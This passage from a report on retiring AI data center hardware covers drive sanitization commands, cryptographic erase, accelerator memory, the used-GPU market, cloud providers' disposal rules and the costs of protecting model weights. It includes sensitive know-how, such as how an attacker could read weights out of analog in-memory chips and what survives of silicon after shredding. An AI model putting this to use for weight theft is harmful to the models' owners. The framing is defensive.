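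NIST now refers owners to the IEEE 2883 standard, which matches sanitization techniques to the type of drive and its interface. Most modern servers use solid-state drives with the NVMe interface, which has two commands for erasing data. Drives differ in which options they support.

| Command | Options | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Format | user data erase, or cryptographic erase | user data in one logical section of the drive, or in all of them |
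| Sanitize | block erase, overwrite, or cryptographic erase | all user data on the drive, including spare areas and caches |

If the server restarts or loses power during a sanitize operation, the drive resumes when it comes back on, and it blocks ordinary reads until the operation finishes. The drive also keeps a status record, which the owner can attach to the certificate. SATA and SAS drives, which use older interfaces, have similar sanitize commands.

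NVIDIA recommends the format command for the DGX H100 and H200. The operator starts the server from an installation disk or USB stick, so that the operating system's drives can be erased too. The operator then opens a command line without loading the installed system, lists the drives, and runs a user data erase on each. A DGX H100 has two operating system drives and eight data drives, so it needs ten commands. The operator should check each drive's serial number against the inventory.

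The NVMe standard allows a drive to do a user data erase by replacing its encryption key if all the data is encrypted, so the operator may not know which technique the drive used. A sanitize command that specifies the technique gives an owner of valuable weights a clearer record.

### How cryptographic erase works

Many server drives are self-encrypting, meaning they encrypt all data before writing it to flash. Cryptographic erase can wipe these drives.

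1. The drive creates a random disk encryption key and keeps it inside the drive.
2. It encrypts all incoming data with this key and decrypts the data when the server reads it. This happens even if the owner never sets a password.
3. If the owner sets a password, known as an authentication key, the drive protects the disk encryption key with it. The drive then locks whenever it loses power.
4. To erase the data, the owner tells the drive to replace the disk encryption key with a new random one. The old data stays in the flash, but the drive can now decrypt it only into noise.
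5. The drive switches off locking and restores the factory password, so the next owner can use it.

NetApp's *How to cryptographically sanitize a system with all self-encrypting disks (SEDs)* describes the last two steps for the company's storage systems and adds that nobody can restore the old key. The process takes seconds regardless of the drive's capacity, because the drive only has to replace the key. An attacker could not realistically guess the old key, because a 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, and trying them all at a billion billion per second would take about 10^59 seconds.

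The method fails if sensitive data reached the drive before encryption was on, or if someone has another copy of the disk encryption key. The first problem is unlikely on a drive that has encrypted everything since it left the factory. It matters more with software encryption, which an owner may have turned on months after the server went into use.

NIST's final guidelines expand the types of keys that owners may erase, and point to the zeroization rules in ISO/IEC 19790, an international standard for cryptographic modules. Zeroization means destroying a key so that nobody can recover it. The guidelines also clarify when cryptographic erase may be acceptable if the keys are managed outside the drive. An external key system may hold copies of the keys in backups, replicas and logs, and the owner would have to account for every copy.

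The owner must also trust the drive's manufacturer, since nothing outside the drive shows whether it destroyed the old key. Running a block erase after the cryptographic erase reduces this risk, because a thief could then recover the data only if both had failed.

### Passwords, encryption keys and the security chip

Discarding the password to a locked drive doesn't erase its disk encryption key, so anyone who finds a copy of the password can still read everything. NVIDIA recommends backing up drive passwords, and its software has a command that exports them all to a file in the server's temporary directory. These backups protect against losing access to the data, but they also mean that an owner can't treat a forgotten password as a cryptographic erase. Once the drive has replaced its disk encryption key, leftover passwords can't be used to read the old data.

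After a DGX restarts and loads its operating system, its software unlocks the data drives automatically. A thief who takes one locked drive can't read it, but someone who receives the whole server with its system drives intact may get the data drives unlocked.

Nvidia's software can keep the passwords on the system drive or in the server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores keys. Nvidia prefers the TPM because passwords stored there survive when an administrator reinstalls the operating system. So reinstalling the system before a sale does not remove them, and the owner has to clear the TPM from the server's setup menu.

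The software also has its own erase command. Nvidia warns that all data will be lost and says the command unlocks the drives, disables locking and removes the RAID array. Nvidia does not mention replacing the disk encryption key, so an owner who needs proof of a purge should also run a sanitize command. The software cannot manage the operating system's drives, even if they are self-encrypting, so those have to be handled separately.

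If the owner of a locked drive has lost the password, a technician can still destroy the data by using a code printed on the drive's label to do a factory reset. This cannot be done remotely because someone has to read the code from the drive.

None of these commands works on a drive that no longer responds. NVIDIA's *Media Retention Services* (2023) describes a way for DGX A100 and H100 customers to keep such a drive instead of returning it for replacement. One service covers failed solid-state drives and another covers all components, and both require a support contract. NVIDIA says components may retain sensitive data "within their system memory". NVIDIA's *Media Retention Service Programs Datasheet* also lists the all-components service for the older DGX-1, so customers were already concerned about returning parts other than drives. The offer is weak evidence that GPUs keep data, because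 many organizations prohibit returning any component that processed sensitive information.

### Accelerators with non-volatile memory

Accelerators that keep their weights in DRAM or SRAM lose them when the power is off, unlike the permanent storage elsewhere in the server. Some designs keep weights in non-volatile memory instead, so the accelerator itself also retains data without power.

Magnetoresistive RAM (MRAM) stores each bit as the direction of magnetization in a tiny layer of metal. The chip reads the bit by measuring electrical resistance, which depends on that direction. The magnetization can last for years without power. NSA discusses MRAM alongside magnetic tape, but it applies its flash rule to MRAM instead of degaussing, the magnetic method it uses for tape. A company not bound by NSA's rule could overwrite MRAM, although NIST would expect evidence that the overwrite reached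 every cell before counting it as a purge.

MRAM has rarely been used to store weights. Gyrfalcon, a US startup, announced a small AI chip with 40 megabytes of MRAM around 2019, but large data center accelerators still rely on HBM, GDDR and SRAM. MRAM and similar memories are more likely to be found in supporting parts. For example, the XE8545's storage controller keeps its configuration in 128 kilobytes of non-volatile SRAM.

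High-bandwidth flash would bring much more permanent storage into the accelerator. It stacks flash dies beside the processor, much like HBM. Sandisk announced the design in 2025 and agreed with SK Hynix, a maker of HBM, to develop a common specification. Sandisk planned to deliver samples in the second half of 2026 and expected the first devices using the flash in early 2027. A first-generation stack would hold 512 gigabytes, enough for more than three copies of the 140-gigabyte model.

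Those copies would remain after the power was cut, and a technician could not remove the flash from the package like a drive from a server. The owner would depend on the manufacturer to provide encryption with an erasable key, or a sanitize command that reaches every block. Buyers of these accelerators should ask about both before purchase, because software may be unable to reach worn-out blocks later.

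### Analog chips that compute where they store

Analog in-memory computing avoids moving weights between memory and processor. The chip stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a cell in a grid, using flash or another non-volatile memory. To multiply the weights by an input, it applies a voltage V_i to each row i of the grid, and the current on column j is

I_j = Σ_i G_ij × V_i

where G_ij is the conductance of the cell at row i and column j. Each cell multiplies its voltage by its conductance, and the currents add up on the shared wire.

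The same operation lets an attacker read out the weights. If the attacker applies a voltage to one row and none to the others, each column's current is proportional to a single weight, so reading a grid with 1,000 rows takes 1,000 measurements. The readings are slightly noisy, but a model that runs on analog hardware has to tolerate imprecise weights anyway. The manufacturer could make this harder by preventing software from choosing the inputs freely or seeing the raw outputs.

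Current analog chips hold only small models. The M1076 from Mythic, a US company, stores up to 80 million weights in flash, so the 70-billion-weight model would need 875 of them. If the manufacturer's software allows it, an owner could clear such a chip by reprogramming its cells, ideally by erasing them and then writing random values. NSA's rules for flash require government users to destroy the chip instead.

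### Chips with weights built into the silicon

A manufacturer can also build a model's weights into a chip's wiring. In February 2026 the Canadian startup Taalas introduced such a chip, which holds the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Taalas sets the weights by changing two metal layers during manufacture. Nobody can overwrite them afterward, and the chip has no encryption key to erase.

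Disposal is easy for this chip because the weights built into it are those of Llama 3.1, which Meta has published. SRAM holds customers' questions and any small adjustments to the model, and it loses them when the power is off. Disposal would be much harder for a developer that built a private model into silicon, because anyone who bought a working chip could run the model without extracting the weights.

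NSA counts read-only memory as a solid-state device, so its staff would have to disintegrate or burn a read-only memory chip. Both methods work less well on wiring than on stored charge. Heat above 500°C should drive the charge out of flash cells, but copper melts at about 1,085°C, so some of the wiring pattern could survive burning at the 500°C minimum. A laboratory could then try to strip the chip layer by layer and photograph the wiring.

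Fragment size also matters more. If the 8 billion weights take four bits each, or 4 gigabytes in total, and cover a chip of about 800 square millimeters, a square fragment 9 millimeters wide, the largest that Australia allows, would carry about 400 megabytes, or a tenth of the model. A 3-millimeter fragment would carry about 45 megabytes. The pattern would not fade after disposal, unlike the charge in a piece of HBM.

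For a private model, the owner would therefore want to melt the chip, grind it much finer than 9 millimeters, or keep it permanently. The owner also can't wipe the chip before sending it to be destroyed, so anyone who stole it on the way would have a working copy of the model.

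## How operators resell, return and destroy accelerators

Few operators say which of the three views they hold. Judging by how they handle retired servers, most rely on cutting the power to clear accelerator memory, though they don't describe this as a data-removal method. They erase or shred the drives, record this, and then test the accelerators and reuse or sell them like any other working part. Some owners of classified machines shred everything. Hardly any operators publish a procedure for overwriting accelerator memory before release.

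### The market for used accelerators

In October 2026, Core 4 Solutions offered a complete AI supercomputer on eBay for $59.7 million. The machine fills 300 racks and has 9,600 Nvidia A100s, each with 40 gigabytes of HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*. The outlet roughly estimates that the A100s account for about $24 million of the asking price, or $2,500 each, but nobody had yet bought the machine.

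Whole racks would be more useful than loose boards to someone buying them to steal data, because the buyer would get every part of the servers' last workload and could see which slot each board was in. After days without power, this would help only if HBM keeps a permanent trace of the data.

Compute Exchange, a marketplace that began by selling reserved GPU time, opened a service for used H100s and A100s in July 2026. Buyers submit requests and the company matches them with suppliers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). Compute Exchange says the requests have ranged from hundreds of GPUs to tens of thousands, but gives no figure for completed sales.

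Operators also resell cards with GDDR memory. TechRadar's *Data centers in China are dumping rare 48GB Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs* cites a DigiTimes Asia report that some Chinese data centers were removing these cards from their racks and selling them for $2,735 to $5,470. Refurbishers usually change the cooler before resale, which exposes the memory chips, but by then the card has normally been unplugged for much longer than an hour.

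Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which makes servers and supercomputers, takes back equipment at renewal centers in Erskine, Scotland, and Andover, Massachusetts. HPE says it processed 4.3 million items in 2025 and that 84% of them were reused or resold (Martins, 2026, *Inside HPE Erskine*). The total is plausible, since Erskine handles 8,000 to 9,000 items a day, or about 2.1 million over 250 working days, and Andover is about the same size. But the figures include office computers. In ITPro's *The long goodnight*, an HPE vice president put the data center share at about half and described it as "highly concentrated in high performance compute product". Neither article gives a number for accelerators.

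It is unclear how soon the largest operators' accelerators reach this market. SK tes (2026), a disposal company, claims that owners now replace GPU-heavy servers after as little as 10 to 18 months, compared with four to six years for ordinary ones. The company profits from faster replacement and attributes the figure to unnamed industry reporting. According to Hashrate Index, a vendor's blog, the big cloud companies' old fleets dominate the supply of used data center GPUs. But Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, told ITPro that these companies move old accelerators to other work internally. Both accounts could be right if the companies reuse accelerators before selling them. An accelerator that first spends years on other jobs will have held several models by the time it is sold, each overwriting the last.

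### Who has the right to decide

The company that runs an accelerator may have no right to destroy it. Lease returns make up 56% of what comes back to HPE, according to Martins. Mark Parsons, who directs the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing center, told ITPro that the supplier normally holds the disposal rights for big systems. Some centers accept this because it lowers the purchase price.

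Leasing may become more common. *AI chip financing*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons, describes a $500 billion arrangement announced by Nvidia that lets technology companies lease its chips instead of buying them. A company that leases accelerators can still overwrite their memory before returning them, but to shred them it would have to negotiate that right in the lease or pay for the hardware.

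Some supplier contracts bar Microsoft from reselling certain parts until their warranty support expires, according to the company's *Four pillars of a successful circular datacenter hardware program* (2025). Microsoft stores those parts for later sale or recycles them.

### One server's route out of the data center

Disposal companies describe much the same sequence of steps. SK tes (2025) lists collection, custody tracking, wiping or shredding, auditing, resale of whole machines or parts, and recycling.

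The process starts with the inventory. Microsoft tags and scans every machine on arrival and assigns it an owner, so a record exists years before the machine retires. At Erskine, HPE gives each incoming item a tracking number, according to Computer Weekly's *HPE refurbishes legacy IT assets to make money for users*. For this server, a careful owner would also list the eight accelerators by serial number, since technicians may have swapped some during repairs.

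Next, the operator decides where the hardware goes. Microsoft uses planning software that gives staff instructions for each component and accounts for security and privacy rules. Dell's *Data Sanitization and Data Destruction Services* offers three choices: wiping at the customer's site, wiping elsewhere followed by resale or recycling, and shredding at the customer's site.

Staff then erase the drives or remove them. HPE uses wiping software from Blancco at Erskine. Reconext sells a system that connects to servers through their management ports and, the company says, erases every drive and switch in a rack at once without anyone removing parts. HPE's separate recycling service destroys all storage devices, typically by shredding and then smelting them. But the standard service ships the hardware to a recycling center first, so owners should wipe the drives before it leaves.

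The next step is to reset the firmware. Google Cloud's *Erase data* gives instructions for servers with HPE's management controller, whose erase function returns the logs and settings to factory defaults. The operator saves the erase report in a tracking system as proof and can then delete the copy on the server. Google warns that an automatic restore might begin when the controller next starts, so someone should check afterward that the old network settings have not come back.

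A technician tests the hardware, because buyers pay more for parts with a test history. The company that wiped the hardware issues a certificate or a log. Dell gives its customers a certificate that it says complies with NIST's guidelines.

Finally, Microsoft ships the server in a locked container with tamper-proof seals, and the recipient counts the contents on arrival. When storage media leave Microsoft's secure area, two employees must supervise the move, and authorized staff stay with the media until they are destroyed. A server sold without its drives would not need that escort, even though its accelerators held the same model weights as the drives.

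### What happens to the accelerator's memory

On this route, nobody overwrites the accelerator's memory to erase it. Reconext says its system erases "every drive, config, and switch" and stress-tests the GPUs in the same pass. A stress test might overwrite much of the old data by accident, but Reconext does not say how much of the memory its test covers, so an owner could not count it as a wipe.

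Big Data Supply, which buys used hardware, tells people selling GPUs to test the card, photograph it from several angles and pack it well. It recommends erasure software for any drives sold with the card.

One seller, Maxicom, offers "Cryptographic Erase on accelerator memory" in *Hyperscaler Tenant Exit*, an advertisement for clearing out data center suites in Malaysia. This is doubtful for most accelerators. An H100, for example, leaves the data in its HBM unencrypted, so there is no key to erase. Maxicom may be using the term loosely for a power cut or an overwrite. A customer should ask which technique it uses on each model of accelerator and what the certificate will state.

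Maxicom's timetable is more useful to an owner than its wiping claim, because the timetable allows three to five days between the first call and a written quote. If the servers are still running then, the owner has time to run an overwriting program as their last job.

In most sales, then, no one certifies the state of the accelerator's memory. The disposal company certifies only the drives. Outside auditors also check procedures at the big cloud companies, as AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says they do for its storage media. But an auditor checking a storage media procedure has no reason to ask about HBM unless the procedure classifies it as storage.

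Operators could fill this gap by adding just one line per board to the certificate, giving the board's serial number and the times it was unplugged and next switched on. Google and Dell both still cite the first revision of NIST's guidelines, which accepted five minutes without power as a purge for DRAM. Any accelerator that has traveled by truck meets that rule.

### What the big cloud providers publish

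The three largest cloud providers publish detailed rules for drives and say almost nothing about accelerator memory.

Amazon sanitizes "all data-storing media" before its staff take server racks apart. It then tests the components and prioritizes reusing certain parts, including GPUs and main memory modules. Parts that work go back to its own data centers. Amazon does not say whether a GPU counts as data-storing media. In its description of data center security, AWS promises to decommission storage devices using NIST's techniques and to keep them under its control until that is done.

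Microsoft reused 3.2 million components inside and outside the company in its 2024 fiscal year. It sells parts to the highest bidder in an online auction for approved disposal companies. Where a valuable part is hard to remove, Microsoft suggests selling the whole machine, which could well apply to accelerators under heavy heat sinks. Some retired servers go to schools and training centers, according to a Microsoft infographic (2025). Microsoft also says a company in Asia puts Microsoft's used memory cards into toys and gaming systems. Microsoft's disposal rule is to clear, purge or destroy "digital media" as NIST advises, and it does not mention GPUs.

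Google Cloud (2024) describes how staff overwrite a retired drive with zeros and verify the result in several steps. If they cannot erase a drive, they lock it away until they can crush or shred it. *The future of media sanitization at Google* (Pescitelli, 2025) announced that the company would start moving to cryptographic erase that November, partly because the old process had led it to destroy many drives that failed verification.

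| Provider | Retired accelerators | Rule for storage media | Rule for accelerator memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | tests GPUs and reuses them in its own data centers | NIST's techniques, before the racks come apart | no public rule found |
| Microsoft | reuses, auctions, donates or recycles parts, without singling out GPUs | clear, purge or destroy, following NIST | no public rule found |
| Google | no public statement found | cryptographic erase, replacing overwriting from November 2025 | no public rule found |

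These companies may do more than they publish. They already have to prevent one cloud customer from reading what the previous customer left in a GPU, so they presumably clear its memory between customers. An accelerator that went through that process after its last job would leave the rack with its memory already overwritten. Accelerators that run a company's own models might skip the process because they never change customers, and they are the most likely to hold private weights.

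### Supercomputers that went to the shredder

Government laboratories publish more about how their machines end, and they treat classified and unclassified machines very differently.

Sierra, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), handled classified data on nuclear weapons. According to LLNL, it had 4,320 servers with four Nvidia V100 GPUs each, or 17,280 GPUs. When Sierra was retired, staff had the system boards and processors shredded and the flash memory ground to powder, according to SlashGear's *One Of The US' Most Powerful Supercomputers Is No Longer Operating*, which cites Wired. Shredding the GPUs would also have destroyed their HBM.

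This is the clearest case of an owner acting on the strict view, but it doesn't show that the laboratory feared leftover data in HBM. Under the NSA's manual, an hour without power would have been enough to clear that memory, but not the flash chips. Finding and removing those chips from 17,280 old modules might have cost more than the modules would fetch. The finer treatment of the flash suggests that staff considered it the greater risk.

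Titan, an unclassified machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, ended in much the same way for a different reason. OLCF, the facility that ran Titan, kept some GPUs as spares, but reselling the rest would not have been profitable. A recycling company took the machine apart by hand and shredded the remaining GPUs to recover precious metals, as OLCF's *Big Iron Afterlife* (2020) describes.

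The same facility did shred hardware to protect its users' data when it retired Alpine, a storage system. OLCF's *Retiring and Shredding the Alpine Storage System* (2024) reports that staff shredded more than 32,000 drives, at one every 10 seconds, although none held classified data. At that rate, the shredding would take about 89 hours.

Some retired US government supercomputers go to researchers and students instead. Jacobson, whose organization receives them, told Route Fifty (2015) that they never arrive with drives or flash memory, which the government considers a security risk. The processors, main memory and motherboards are left in because "they are not used to store that kind of data". This practice follows the relaxed view, and it predates the use of accelerators to hold valuable model weights for months.

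### Failed boards

A failed accelerator under warranty usually goes back to its vendor in exchange for a working one, and the vendor may repair it and send it to someone else.

A very large operator can avoid most returns. Each of Amazon's regional recovery centers has a laboratory where technicians inspect used parts, make minor repairs and test them under simulated data center loads. A GPU that passes the tests goes back into service without leaving the company, so only Amazon employees could read its memory.

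Smaller owners have to rely on contracts such as Nvidia's media retention service for failed components. Those who need one should buy it with the hardware, since they can't predict which boards will fail.

For most failed boards, an hour unplugged before the return is enough to clear the charge left in memory. The owner could lock up boards that held the most valuable weights until they are destroyed, as Google does with drives it cannot erase.

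### Known leaks from retired hardware

There appears to be no documented case of anyone recovering data from the memory of a resold GPU. This is weak evidence that resale is safe, because buyers of used accelerators generally want to run them, few have tried to search the memory for leftover data, and a spy who succeeded would not publish the result.

The nearest case to data being left on a resold accelerator involves computers from Tesla cars. InsideEVs' *Tesla Data Leak* reported that in 2020 a security researcher known as GreenTheOnly bought four used media and Autopilot computers on eBay and found the previous owners' data on them. The data included home and work addresses, Wi-Fi passwords, call lists and stored logins for services such as Netflix, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Tesla Car Parts Found on eBay Containing User Data*. Tesla runs its driver-assistance models on the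 Autopilot computers, so some of this hardware was a kind of AI accelerator. But the computers were shipped without power, so the data must have been in non-volatile storage.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, first wrote that the data on the used Tesla computers had survived a factory reset. He later corrected this in *Used Tesla Components Contain Personal Information* (2020), writing that nobody had reset the computers and that technicians had apparently left the data in place to transfer it to the new ones. But Tesla told a customer that thieves had taken the units and that its service centers do wipe the computers they remove, according to InsideEVs. If so, the thieves took the units before they were wiped, which could also happen to accelerators waiting in a storeroom to be wiped or shredded.

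Morgan Stanley, the US bank, paid $155 million in fines and settlements for failing to retire its equipment properly, according to Compute Law Blog. The bank had hired a moving company with no experience in destroying data, and some of its drives ended up on an internet auction site with customers' records still on them.

The security company Rapid7 (2019) published a smaller test of the same weakness. One of its researchers spent six months extracting data from secondhand devices bought from shops and charities that had promised to wipe them, and found that many had not. An owner who hands accelerators to a disposal company also relies on the contractor to carry out any wipe it promises, whereas the accelerators lose power whether or not the contractor is honest.

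### What each choice would cost

The eBay machine is a realistic example for comparing resale with destruction. It has 9,600 A100s in 1,200 servers, and Tom's Hardware's estimate works out to $2,500 per A100.

If a technician spends five minutes per server starting an overwriting program and filing its log, the whole machine takes 100 hours of labor. At $60 an hour, that costs $6,000, or about 63 cents per accelerator.

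Shredding itself is also cheap. The University of Michigan's *Sanitize Devices and Media Before Disposal* lists a price of $3 per device for drives and other media. An accelerator module is heavier and needs its heat sink removed. If shredding one costs ten times as much, shredding all 9,600 would cost $288,000, about 1.2% of the $24 million in lost sales. The owner could still sell the remaining hardware, including about $4 million worth of processors and main memory.

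If a leak of the owner's best model would cost $200 million, as assumed earlier, a precaution is worth its cost when it lowers the chance of a leak by more than that cost divided by $200 million. A 1-terabyte model fills 25 of these A100s, so one copy occupies four servers, or 32 accelerators.

| Choice | Cost, including lost sales | Reduction in the chance of a leak that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
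| Leave everything unplugged for a day | close to nothing | close to nothing |
| Overwrite and check all 9,600 | $6,000 | 0.003 percentage points |
| Shred the 32 that held one copy | about $81,000 | 0.04 percentage points |
| Shred all 9,600 | about $24.3 million | 12 percentage points |

The last two rows use as their baseline boards that the owner has already overwritten and left without power. The remaining risk, from a permanent trace in HBM or from the board's non-volatile chips, is unproven. A 12-point reduction is therefore hard to believe, but a reduction of 0.04 points, or one chance in 2,500, is small enough that a cautious owner might pay for it. The overwrite costs so little that it makes sense even for an owner who is almost certain that cutting the power was enough.

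Newer accelerators cost more to destroy because they have a higher resale value, and the weights they held are also the most current. Resale prices then fall quickly. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that every 12 to 18 months, a new generation of Nvidia chips lowers what buyers will pay for older ones. If a used A100 lost 30% of its price each year, keeping it in locked storage for two years before selling it would cost the owner about $1,275 in resale value, and a one-week delay would cost about $17.
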